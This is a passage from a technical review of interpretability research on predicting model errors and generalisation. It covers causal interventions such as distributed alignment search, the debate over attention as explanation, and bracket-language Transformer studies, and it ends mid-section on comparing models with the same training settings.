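A network has no named variables, and a value like "second" usually extends over many entries of a vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), therefore learns which directions within the vector to copy. If the rows of a matrix Q are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the intervention gives the base the new vector

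r_new = r_base + QᵀQ (r_source − r_base)

Multiplying by QᵀQ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. Suppose the vectors have two entries and the only chosen direction is (0.6, 0.8). The base vector (1, 0) has a component of 0.6 along it, and the source vector (0, 7) has a component of 5.6. The intervention adds the difference, 5, times (0.6, 0.8) to the base vector, which gives (4, 4). The result has the source's component along the chosen direction and the base's component at right angles to it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that DAS leaves the other directions for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour.

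For each pair of prompts, the high-level model determines what the network should output after the swap. DAS gradually adjusts the directions to make that output more probable, without changing the network's weights. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs per task, all from prompts the network had answered correctly, and searched for the best layers, token positions and number of directions. They located the position variable in layers 9 to 12, at the second mention of the repeated name, using 256 of the vector's 4,096 directions.

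Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the output predicted by the hypothesised algorithm. A score of 1 for every variable means that swaps have the same effects in the network as in the algorithm. Even then, the part of the network matched to a variable may store something more basic than that variable. *Finding Alignments* reports a perfect match for a variable representing whether one word entails another, but on closer inspection the representation consisted of smaller representations of each word's identity.

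### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Huang and colleagues propose two ways of using a located variable to predict whether a new answer is right. One, counterfactual simulation, copies the variable from the new prompt (the source) into prompts with known, correct answers (the bases). If the model has solved the new prompt in its usual way, the copied variable should control the output on all of these bases. If copying it has no consistent effect, the model's answer to the new prompt is probably wrong.

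One of their tests replaces American names with the names of Chinese poets, written in Chinese characters. Suppose the prompt says that Li Qingzhao and Ouyang Xiu were at a school and that Li Qingzhao decided to give someone a computer. The model answers Ouyang Xiu. The prediction then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the part of its state that holds the position variable.
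2. Infer the variable's value from the answer. Ouyang Xiu is the second name, so the value should be "second".
3. Copy the saved part into the run on a base prompt, such as the one about Maria and Peter, and check whether the answer changes to Peter.
4. Repeat this with other bases and calculate the share that give the expected name.

For k bases, the score is

score = (1/k) × (number of bases that output the expected name after the swap)

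If nine out of ten bases output their second name, the score is 0.9 and the answer about Ouyang Xiu is probably right. A score of 0.1 would mean the answer is probably wrong. Another version averages a measure based on the probabilities of the expected output tokens, which is useful when an answer is hard to extract from a longer text. Using many bases shows whether the copied value controls the output when everything else in the prompt varies.

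The method can miss a consistent mistake. If the model wrongly computed "first" and answered Li Qingzhao, the swaps would match that answer and the score would be high. Huang and colleagues allow the expected value to come from the prompt instead of the model's answer, which would catch this mistake. But anyone who can work out the value from the prompt has already solved the task and could check the answer directly.

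Value probing takes less compute because it needs no swaps. Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier to recognise the variable's value ("first" or "second") from the located part of the state, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. The score for a new prompt is the probability that the classifier gives to the more likely value. If it gives "second" a probability of 0.97, the model has probably computed the variable clearly, whereas 0.55 suggests that it has not.

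### Ten changes to the prompts

Huang and colleagues mainly tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that Meta released in 2024, on five tasks. Besides indirect object identification, these were:

- PriceTag, in which the model judges whether a price lies within a range.
- RAVEL, in which it names the country that a city belongs to.
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.
- UnlearnHP, in which its instructions are to pretend to know nothing about the Harry Potter books. It then has to say which book a passage comes from, and its answer counts as right if it does not reveal the source.

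The researchers made two changes to the prompts for each task that left the task the same but lowered the model's accuracy. Out-of-distribution (OOD) therefore has a slightly different meaning here. A prompt is OOD if it differs from those on which the researchers located the mechanism, whether or not Llama saw similar text in training.

Huang and colleagues compared their predictors with two older methods, confidence scores and correctness probes. A confidence score is based on the probability that the model gives its own output. A correctness probe is a linear classifier trained on the model's internal vectors to tell right answers from wrong ones. They placed probes at the last token of the prompt, at tokens irrelevant to the task, and at the locations of the causal variables. The table gives the AUROC of four of these predictors on the changed prompts.

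| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence score | Probe at last token | Probe at causal location | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, lira sign | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| PriceTag, typos | 96%, 80% | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.862 | 0.875 |
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Indirect object, rewording | 98%, 71% | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.665 | 0.815 |
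| RAVEL, another language | 90%, 86% | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, unusual examples | 90%, 78% | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, new option labels | 65%, 60% | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.765 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passage | 97%, 96% | 0.626 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, rewording | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |
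| Mean | | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.781 | 0.862 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor on eight of the ten changes. Both of these probes did better than it on the new option labels in MMLU. On the longer Harry Potter passages, a different confidence score, based only on the tokens that contain the answer, did better, reaching 0.931.

Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84% over earlier methods. This is a difference in AUROC points. Counterfactual simulation averaged 0.862, and the earlier method with the best average scored 0.723. But different earlier methods did best on different changes, and a developer who knew which one to use each time would have averaged 0.80, only about 0.06 below counterfactual simulation. Some of the eight wins are also narrow. With typos in PriceTag, counterfactual simulation led the last-token probe by 0.035, while its own score had a standard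 deviation of 0.050.

Results on familiar prompts can be misleading. The last-token probe averaged 0.88 on them, almost as high as counterfactual simulation at 0.90, but fell to 0.71 on the changed prompts. When Huang and colleagues reworded the indirect-object prompts, the probe did worse than guessing. Confidence scores also became less reliable, falling from 0.80 to 0.72 in the version shown in the table.

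A more specific test of the causal claim compares probes that differ only in where they read the model's state. In MMLU and UnlearnHP, the causal variable is at the last token, so the last-token probe and the causal-location probe are practically the same. In the other three tasks, the probe at the causal location did better on all six changes, with a mean of 0.81 against 0.70. This is good evidence that the location matters, because both probes use the same training method. On the reworded indirect-object prompts, however, a probe at irrelevant tokens scored 0.749, higher than the probe at the causal location.

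Huang and colleagues also varied the size of the shift in RAVEL by putting two example cities from the same country before the question, and they tried seven countries. Knowing the mechanism helped most when the model was least accurate. With Vietnamese examples, the model's accuracy fell by only one percentage point, and the best confidence score matched counterfactual simulation at 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model made many more mistakes, and the best confidence score fell to 0.74 while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. (The paper gives the model's accuracy with the Suriname examples as 78% in one table and 72% in another.)

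All these test sets contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but only 4% of the model's answers about longer Harry Potter passages are wrong. A developer who used the predictor to flag errors on those passages could still get many false alarms for each real error.

### What the method needs, and where it fails

Counterfactual simulation requires knowing the mechanism, sometimes in considerable detail. In PriceTag, the high-level model has one variable for whether the price is above the lower bound and another for whether it is below the upper bound. To test a "yes" answer, Huang and colleagues copied each check into a base input where only that check had failed. Both swaps should change the base's answer to "yes". A "no" answer is more complicated because the model may skip the second check once the first has failed, so they had to allow for this shortcut when interpreting the swaps.

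No such account exists for most of MMLU, whose subjects range from abstract algebra to international law, so Huang and colleagues used the one thing the questions share, the position of the chosen option. On familiar questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below a plain confidence score at 0.810. On the changed questions, it scored higher than confidence in one comparison and lower in the other. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that partial knowledge is already useful. It also suggests that the advantage shrinks when researchers know how the model selects an option but not how it works out which option is right.

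Causal features are not always good predictors. Higher interchange intervention accuracy generally went with higher AUROC, but this relationship disappeared as the accuracy approached 1. Some features in early layers strongly controlled the output yet poorly predicted whether it was correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not its final answer is right. If the errors arise later in the network, these features would not help predict them.

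Value probing had a mean AUROC of only 0.75 on the changed prompts, not much better than the confidence score. One possible reason is that a linear classifier can assign high confidence to a state unlike anything in its training data if the state lies far from the boundary between the two values. So the large average gain comes from counterfactual simulation and does not extend to every method that uses causal features. Counterfactual simulation needs the most compute of the methods because it runs the model again for every base, which is why Huang and colleagues did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model. But it needs no examples of wrong answers, which may be rare.

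Campos and colleagues adapted both methods to a different task, in which a model judges whether a program is correct and the predictor estimates whether to trust that judgement. For the model Qwen3-Coder-30B, a value probe beat the best non-causal predictor by an average of 0.04 AUROC when the programming language changed. They found no consistent advantage for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, or when they switched to a different set of programming problems. The benefit for Qwen came from the learned directions, not the swaps, whereas Huang and colleagues had better results with the swaps. The evidence for causal features is encouraging, but how much they help depends heavily on the model, the task and the kind of shift.

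### Where the two approaches meet

Huang and colleagues predict individual answers from one model, while Li and colleagues predict which rule each of many models has learned. Their AUROC of 0.86 and precision of 0.96 therefore do not show which method is better.

The non-causal probes in Huang and colleagues' study read the residual stream, where each layer adds its output to a running vector at each position. None of the study's baselines uses attention patterns, so the results show that causal features can predict better than confidence scores and certain probes, but not that they predict better than attention patterns. Li and colleagues cite the study as evidence that causal features predict errors better than non-causal ones, but respond that causal experiments in their own setting can mislead researchers about which structures are predictive.

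Research on image classifiers comes closer to a causal predictor that works across models. For each class of image, Banerjee and colleagues extract a circuit, the small part of the network that recognises it. They score a model highly if its circuit for each class stays similar across image styles and its circuits for different classes remain distinct. This score ranked classifiers by OOD accuracy much better than CKA, a common measure of how similar two sets of activations are, which had a rank correlation of only 0.58 with that accuracy. *Inside-Out* likewise uses circuits in vision Transformers to choose between models before deployment. But Banerjee and colleagues' 48 classifiers span four architectures and four training objectives, and ranking such different models is probably easier than distinguishing two parenthesis classifiers that differ only in their seeds. The comparison with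 CKA also doesn't test attention patterns, because CKA does not measure them.

A direct comparison would require both kinds of predictor to forecast the same outcome for the same models from the same ID data. The parenthesis classifiers would suit this test because researchers can simulate an OOD string by combining the states of two ID strings. For example, the base could be the properly nested string `((()))`, and the source could be either `())(((` or `(((())`. Each source has four opening and two closing parentheses, so both rules reject it, but only `())(((` contains a violation token.

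If a model follows NESTED and stores whether a string contains a violation, copying this variable from `())(((` into the base should make the model reject the base. Copying it from `(((())` should leave the answer unchanged. The first swap puts the model in a state that combines equal counts with a violation, as in `())(`, a combination no ID string has. A model that follows EQUAL-COUNT does not use violations, so DAS should find no directions that have this effect. Swap accuracy would give each of the 180 deeper classifiers a score. Researchers could then compare the AUROC of this score for predicting NESTED with the AUROC of the hierarchical heads.

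They would have to run the search separately for every classifier and test the directions on strings not used to find them. Ordinary DAS also requires a manual search for the size of the variable's representation, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), the source of the PriceTag mechanism, presents a version that learns the size. A flexible search might find directions that change the answer through a route the model does not normally use. Campos and colleagues therefore compare their learned directions with the same number of random ones, and a fair test would need that control too. Even if the causal score were slightly better, reading attention patterns might still be more practical because it needs no search.

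Researchers could also make the comparison on Huang and colleagues' tasks. They could train a probe on the attention from the last token to each name in ordinary indirect-object prompts, then test it on the prompts with Chinese names. If the probe did as well as counterfactual simulation, researchers could make reliable predictions on this task without first knowing what causes the model's answers.

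## The case against reading attention: many patterns fit the same behaviour

Two models can give the same outputs while attending to very different parts of the input. Researchers first showed this by altering the attention weights of trained models. Later work proved it mathematically and demonstrated it by training the same small network many times. Sceptics conclude that attention patterns are a poor guide to what a model computes. If they are right, a head that picks out violation tokens on familiar strings may be little help in predicting how the model will treat `())(`.

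### The dispute of 2019

Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest attention weights as the reason for a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether this was justified, mostly using LSTMs rather than Transformers. Each LSTM read a text in both directions and produced a vector for each word, and a single attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognising diabetes from hospital records and answering questions about news articles.

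Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. One was how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in the word, and the other was how much the output changes when the word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Attention and the first measure had an average τ of 0.37 on long film reviews, but only about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. When they replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. They suspected that the LSTM mixes information from the whole text into every position, so the weight on a position no longer corresponds to a single word. Transformers also mix information between positions, so the same problem can arise in their later layers.

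For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of a trained model and left everything else as it was. One model gave a scathing film review a score of 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), with a large weight on the word "waste". Shuffling the weights typically changed this score by only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the output. For this review, they found a set that emphasised "was" instead. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was the records of diabetic patients, where a few words probably decide the answer.

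Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether the vectors that attention averages matter more to a model's decision when their weights are larger. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the decision changed. According to a later survey, *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), larger weights generally had more effect on the decision but did not fully identify the vectors that mattered most.

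Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a model's attention weights come from a component trained together with the rest of the model, so replacing them by hand, separately for each text, does not show that any trained model would attend that way. They also argued that an explanation can be good without being the only one. Long film reviews average 179 words and the model outputs a single number for each, so many different weighted averages will produce nearly the same result.

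They then trained models with uniform attention, which did almost as well as ordinary ones on some of the datasets, so those datasets could not be used to settle whether attention explains anything. They also trained models with eight different random seeds to measure how much attention varies by chance. It varied little on short film-review sentences but a great deal on the records of patients without diabetes, so Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those records were less remarkable.

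Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained LSTMs to imitate an ordinary model's outputs while attending differently. The LSTMs could do this, but their attention differed less from the ordinary model's than the weights Jain and Wallace chose separately for each text. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the ordinary model's, Wiegreffe and Pinter used them in a simple network that processes each word separately. The table gives the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

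| Attention weights used | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review sentences | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From an ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the ordinary LSTM's attention weights were much more useful than the alternatives, so they contained information about which words matter, even though other weights could have produced the same outputs.

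*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that both sides were asking which input words are responsible for a single prediction, and recommends methods designed to answer that question. The advice has largely held. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats the finding that a model's output does not determine its attention, and describes as standard two methods that trace influence through all of a Transformer's layers. Forecasting which rule a model will follow is a different problem, which the 2019 experiments did not address.

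### Why finished pairs of brackets must cancel

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the sceptical case about Transformers in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using a task close to the parenthesis problem. By "myopic" they mean methods that examine one component of a network at a time. Their strings contain several types of bracket, which must be properly nested, so `[()]` is allowed and `([)]` is not. Such strings form a Dyck language, which is bounded if the nesting depth, the running difference o(j) − c(j), never exceeds a fixed limit.

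The models predict the next symbol instead of classifying finished strings. Any closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed bracket. After `[()`, for example, the only closing bracket allowed is `]`. The obvious way to predict the right closing bracket with attention is for a head to attend to that unclosed bracket, which Wen and colleagues call a stack-like pattern. Earlier researchers had seen such patterns in trained Transformers and proved that these patterns can solve the task.

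Wen and colleagues asked what a two-layer Transformer needs to predict correctly for inputs of every length. They assumed that its first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. This should make the second layer unusually easy to interpret, and models without this restriction have even more possible solutions.

In the second layer, the last position adds up the weighted value vectors of all the brackets so far. A finished pair, such as the `()` in `[()`, does not affect which closing bracket comes next. Wen and colleagues prove that the contributions of its two brackets must cancel.

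Suppose that finished bracket pairs don't cancel out completely. In an invented example, an open `[` adds (1, 0) to the total, an open `(` adds (−1, 0), and each finished pair leaves a small remainder of (0, 0.1). After `[` and one finished pair the total is (1, 0.1), and after 100 pairs it is (1, 10). The network then scales the total to length one, which gives about (0.10, 0.995). With an open `(` instead, the result would be (−0.10, 0.995). As more pairs are added, the two vectors become almost identical, and the model can no longer predict which closing bracket is due.

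The pairs can cancel only if the head's scores satisfy what Wen and colleagues call the balance condition. Write s(x, q) for the score that bracket x receives when the model reads from closing bracket q. If a and b are the opening and closing brackets of a pair, the condition is:

s(a, q) − s(b, q) is the same for every q after which some bracket is still open

Softmax turns a fixed difference in scores into a fixed ratio of weights. If the opening bracket always gets twice the weight of its partner, their contributions cancel when the opening bracket's value vector is half as long as its partner's and points in the opposite direction. If the ratio changed with q, no fixed value vectors could cancel every time.

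Under mild assumptions, every model that predicts perfectly at all lengths satisfies this condition. Conversely, if the condition holds, a model can solve the task with suitable value vectors and a large enough feed-forward network. The condition restricts how a head divides its weight within a pair, but not between pairs or among the brackets that are still open. So a model can predict perfectly whether a head concentrates on the first bracket, the last one or none in particular.

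### Solving the task with uniform attention

Uniform attention satisfies the balance condition because all the scores are equal, so their differences are zero. Wen and colleagues construct a Transformer that uses uniform attention to solve the task. Its first layer must compute each bracket's depth, which requires slightly more than the averaging that detects violation tokens.

The string begins with a special start token, whose value vector is (0, 1). Each opening bracket has the value (1, 0) and each closing bracket (−1, 0), whatever its type. Every position takes a plain average of the start token and all brackets up to and including its own. For the string `[()` this gives:

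| String so far | Sum of values | Average | First entry divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[` | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 |
| `[(` | (2, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | 2 |
| `[()` | (1, 1) | (1/4, 1/4) | 1 |

The last column is the nesting depth. Without the start token, `(` and `((` would both have an average of 1, and the network could not distinguish depth 1 from depth 2.

The feed-forward network then combines each bracket's depth with its type. In the second layer, the `[` at depth 1 has value vector w, the `(` that opens depth 2 has v, and the `)` that closes it has −v. If the start token contributes nothing, the uniform average over the four tokens is (w + v − v) / 4 = w/4. Only the open square bracket's vector remains, so if the next token is a closing bracket, it must be `]`. In longer strings, each combination of type and depth has its own direction, and the network can pick out the innermost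 open bracket from the average.

This model's attention has the same flat pattern for every string of a given length. Wen and colleagues also trained Transformers with attention fixed to be uniform, and these reached more than 99% accuracy. It is therefore unsurprising that some parenthesis classifiers follow NESTED without a hierarchical head.

It is also possible to make the opposite error and see meaning in patterns the task doesn't require. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer Transformer only to copy bracket strings, which it did with over 96% accuracy. Some layers had patterns that looked meaningful, such as attending to closing brackets. Copying doesn't require these patterns, or any attention at all, because each position can pass its own symbol up through the layers.

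### How much trained models' patterns varied

These constructions matter in practice because training does not always produce the stack-like pattern. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, single-head Transformers on strings of fewer than 28 symbols, with two types of bracket and a maximum depth of 4. All the models were at least 97% accurate on familiar strings. Their second-layer patterns varied with the random seed, the learning rate and the way the model encoded positions, and most were not stack-like.

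The researchers measured the variation by giving two models the same string and summing the squared differences between their corresponding attention weights. Across 40 seeds, the average for one 16-symbol string was 2.20 for models that encode positions and 2.27 for models that do not, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer to provide only type and depth, the average fell to 0.24. Training therefore arrives at many different patterns, but a more constrained design can make them much more consistent.

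This measure is not well suited to deciding whether attention can predict a rule. In the string `()))`, the third and fourth symbols are violation tokens. One head might give the four symbols weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.8, and another 0.05, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.1. The distance between them is 0.98, although both favour the violation tokens. Weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 are only 0.04 away from 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, although only the first set favours the violation tokens. Models can therefore differ greatly by this measure and still share the feature a forecaster needs.

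Some of the variation was also quite orderly. When Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with incomplete strings, the average distance between models with an ordinary first layer rose to between 11 and 15. They attribute this mainly to some models attending more to the current position and others to the start of the string. A forecaster needs differences like this, because a pattern shared by every model cannot distinguish between them. But they did not test whether the two groups treated unfamiliar strings differently.

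### A measure of balance that tracked accuracy on longer strings

Wen and colleagues did find one internal quantity, which they call balance violation, that tracked behaviour outside the training distribution. It is the size of the remainder left by a finished pair of brackets, relative to the head's total output on a short reference string, averaged over bracket types and depths. Researchers can calculate it from the model's parameters and its internal vectors for individual brackets, without running the model on any unfamiliar string.

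The strings in the OOD test were 400 to 500 symbols long, around 16 times as long as the training strings. Among models with the simplified first layer, those with higher balance violation were less accurate on the long strings. So the paper, though best known for its scepticism, contains a successful example of what Li and colleagues propose, an internal measurement that predicts how models will generalise.

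However, the example gives only limited support to reading attention. Balance violation depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights, so the attention pattern alone does not reveal it. Wen and colleagues found it by deriving what the whole second layer must do, and they recommend this kind of analysis over inspecting single components.

The correlation also disappeared in the experiments with incomplete strings. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that balance violation may not predict accuracy on longer strings in that setting. Their theorem shows that a model needs zero violation to be right at every length, but not that the one with the smaller violation of two imperfect models will make fewer mistakes.

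They also tried to reduce the violation directly by placing extra nested pairs in front of training strings and penalising the model if its predictions for the rest of the string changed. This lowered balance violation and improved accuracy on long strings, even in the setting where the correlation had disappeared. But the penalty might have improved accuracy for reasons other than better balance, because it teaches models to ignore finished pairs, which long strings require anyway.

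### Simplified models that fail on unfamiliar strings

Researchers usually simplify a head before they interpret it, for instance by looking only at its largest attention weight. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplification that works on familiar inputs also works on unfamiliar ones. They trained two-layer Transformers with one head per layer on 200,000 bracket strings, with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. The models had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket.

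| Test strings | What is new | Accuracy of the original models |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | The bracket types, such as `[]()` after training on `()[]` | Perfect |
| Unseen structure | The order of opening and closing brackets | Nearly perfect |
| Unseen depth | Nesting deeper than in training | About 75% |

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second-layer head in three ways. First, they used singular value decomposition to keep only the few directions in which its keys and queries vary most on training strings. Second, they replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small set of typical vectors. Third, they left the keys and queries unchanged but gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

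The simplified model kept only four of the 32 directions, and its predictions matched the original's nearly 100% of the time on seen structures. They matched much less often on unseen structures, although the original model handled those almost perfectly. Anyone who relied on the simplified version would therefore have underestimated how well the original generalises. Replacing keys and queries with typical vectors also worked less well on unfamiliar strings. Giving all the attention to one position worked well on unseen structures, but on deeper strings this version was slightly more accurate than the original, so anyone who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original generalises.

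Part of the explanation may be that the simplified keys and queries keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lose finer distinctions. Coarse information is often enough for familiar strings. Friedman and colleagues suggest that some features vary little in the training data but matter for generalisation, so a method that keeps only the largest sources of variation will discard them.

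They found a similar problem in somewhat larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying a head changed more predictions on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The effect was greatest for a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the text. When the model had to complete a repeated word, simplifying this head left 75% of predictions unchanged on Java, but as few as 61% on other languages. But they found no noticeable gap on Java code with deeper nesting.

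Calling a head hierarchical is also a simplification, since it reduces thousands of attention weights to a yes or no. The label may likewise stop being accurate on OOD strings, where some of Li and colleagues' heads do change role. But Friedman and colleagues' test was more demanding, because it required a simplified model to reproduce the original's answers to individual inputs. To forecast which rule a model will follow, the label only needs to be more common among models that follow NESTED.

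Friedman and colleagues also conclude that attention may still explain some of the original model's errors on the deeper strings, if researchers do not oversimplify it first. The model sometimes gave its largest weight to the right bracket and still made the wrong prediction. The largest weight could not explain these errors, but the rest of the pattern could help, because the model also gave more attention to other brackets.

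### Why a population can still show a correlation

Li and colleagues accept that models rarely need a specific attention pattern to perform well, citing Wen and colleagues and the critical papers of 2019. In their own models, forcing every head to attend uniformly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. A uniform average is enough to show whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so the models can classify their training data without any hierarchical head.

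They answer that a pattern can predict a behaviour without being necessary for it. In an invented population, 60 of 100 models that follow NESTED have a hierarchical head, as do 3 of 100 models that follow EQUAL-COUNT. Models with or without the head can follow either rule, so a model's attention doesn't prove which rule it follows. But 60 of the 63 models with the head follow NESTED, so predicting NESTED from the head has a precision of 0.95. The sceptics' constructions show that a combination of pattern and behaviour can exist, but not how often training produces it, which is what the forecast depends on.

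Training does produce some patterns much more often than others. Among the parenthesis classifiers that have a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 81% have only sign-matching heads, 9% have only violation-detecting heads, and most of the rest have both.

The network's architecture affects these preferences. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that Transformers with more heads did better on two synthetic tasks that depend on finding the right attention pattern. The proposed explanation is that heads learn independently, so having more of them makes it more likely that one learns the right pattern. If so, changing the architecture could change how common a pattern is, and therefore how precise a forecast can be. Wen and colleagues' results also suggest this, since fixing the first layer reduced the variation between seeds to about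 a ninth of what it had been.

Attention patterns could still help predict generalisation despite the large variation that Wen and colleagues found between seeds. They compared models that were equally accurate on familiar strings, without grouping them by their behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Some of the variation could therefore have reflected differences in how the models would generalise, and the result for balance violation suggests that differences inside such models sometimes reflect this. The parenthesis study grouped its models by behaviour and found a strong association between that behaviour and attention patterns.

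The sceptics' original criticism still holds despite this reply. A heatmap from one model does not establish which words caused its output or which algorithm it uses. A developer who finds a hierarchical head in a new parenthesis classifier can reasonably expect the classifier to follow NESTED, but only because most similar models with such heads did. Someone who has trained a single model and has no comparable models to test lacks that evidence.

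Even then, attention can be useful in combination with other evidence. Wen and colleagues say their results do not rule out understanding a particular model by analysing how its components work together. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Gurnee and colleagues did something similar for a counting task. Gurnee and colleagues used attention patterns to predict a specific way the model would fail, then confirmed the prediction by constructing a "visual illusion".

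## Whether attention adds anything to knowing the training settings

A developer who trains a model already knows its depth and weight decay. In the parenthesis study, the training settings are a better guide than attention patterns to which rule a model follows, provided the developer has seen how other models with the same settings behave. Among models with the same depth and weight decay, attention patterns still help identify those that follow NESTED, but less reliably than across all the models.

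### How pooling two depths can create a correlation

Depth affects both the heads and the rule, since one-layer models have no hierarchical heads and never follow NESTED. The effect of weight decay depends on depth. Every one-layer model with non-zero weight decay follows EQUAL-COUNT. Weight decay favours EQUAL-COUNT in three-layer models too, but in two-layer models it favours NESTED.

Li and colleagues found that weight decay also makes sign-matching heads more common, at least when they classified heads by their attention on OOD strings. In two-layer models, weight decay could make the heads and the rule appear together even if the two were otherwise unrelated. In three-layer models, it may instead hide part of a real link.

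The figures in this table are invented. At each depth, models with the head are exactly as likely to follow NESTED as models without it.

| Invented population | Models with the head | Of these, NESTED | Models without the head | Of these, NESTED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 two-layer models | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| 100 three-layer models | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| All 200 models | 100 | 78 (78%) | 100 | 42 (42%) |

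Most models with the head have two layers, and two-layer models usually follow NESTED. This is the only reason the head seems to nearly double a model's chance of following NESTED when the models are pooled. The head would predict NESTED with an AUROC of 0.69 across all 200 models but only 0.5 among models of the same depth. Depth would predict it with an AUROC of 0.81.

So a correlation across models trained with different settings does not show that attention adds anything to knowing those settings. To show that, researchers have to compare attention with a predictor that uses only the settings, or compare models with the same settings, and Li and colleagues did both.

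### The held-out test

Li and colleagues tested three predictors on models they had not used for fitting. The first predicts NESTED if a model has at least one hierarchical head on ID strings. The second, a random forest, combines the votes of many decision trees and uses only general statistics about the model's attention. The third, a logistic regression, turns a weighted sum of the model's depth, heads per layer and weight decay into a probability. It uses nothing from inside the trained model.

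In one version, the researchers fitted the predictors on 150 of the 270 models, chosen at random, and tested the predictors on the other 120. They repeated this for 50 draws. In the other version, they held out all 30 models with one combination of depth and weight decay and fitted the predictors on models with other combinations.

| Predictor | AUROC, random draws | AUROC, unseen combination |
|---|---|---|
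| Hierarchical-head rule | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Random forest on attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings predict best in the random draws because the 150 models normally include several with the same depth and weight decay as each test model. The regression can therefore learn how often each combination leads to NESTED. A developer with such a population would predict better by looking up the settings than by inspecting the heads.

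The random draws also include the one-layer models, which are easy cases for any predictor that uses depth. If 126 of the 180 deeper models follow NESTED, then 90 of the 144 models that don't follow it have one layer. If the regression ranked all 90 below every NESTED model and scored 0.95 overall, its AUROC among the deeper models would be about 0.87. The hierarchical-head rule's AUROC would fall less, because the rule doesn't distinguish one-layer models from NESTED models that have no hierarchical head. The gap between attention and the settings would probably be smaller in a test restricted to deeper models.

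For unseen combinations, the regression falls to 0.54, which is close to guessing. This comparison is biased in favour of attention, because the 30 held-out models all have the same depth and weight decay. The regression can distinguish them only by their number of heads per layer, which made no significant difference to the rule, so it could hardly have scored much above 0.5, whatever it had learned from the other models. AUROC measures only how a predictor ranks models against each other, so the regression could have correctly predicted that 80% of the 30 models follow NESTED and still scored 0.5.

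The scores of 0.73 and 0.75 are more informative because they show that attention can distinguish between models that the settings cannot separate. They are also well below the 0.85 and 0.88 from the random draws, which suggests that attention did better there partly because the settings differed.

AUROC requires at least one model of each kind, and only six of the nine combinations of depth and weight decay had both. The three one-layer combinations contain no NESTED models, so the six are presumably those with two or three layers. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' report that all models with two layers and a weight decay of 0.01 learn NESTED, probably because they define NESTED in two ways. In the held-out test, a model counts as NESTED if it falls in the NESTED region of their classification map, while elsewhere it needs an OOD accuracy above 50%. Very few of these 30 two-layer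 models can fall outside the region, so the score for this combination may depend on how a predictor ranks one or two of them.

Li and colleagues report results for settings and attention separately, but not for the two together. A combined predictor would show most directly whether attention adds anything to the settings. It would probably do better than 0.95, since attention can distinguish models with identical regression inputs, but the improvement could be small.

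### Comparing models with the same settings

Li and colleagues also compared the OOD accuracy of models with and without hierarchical heads. They used the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to rank above those in another. They report a significant difference for four sets of models:

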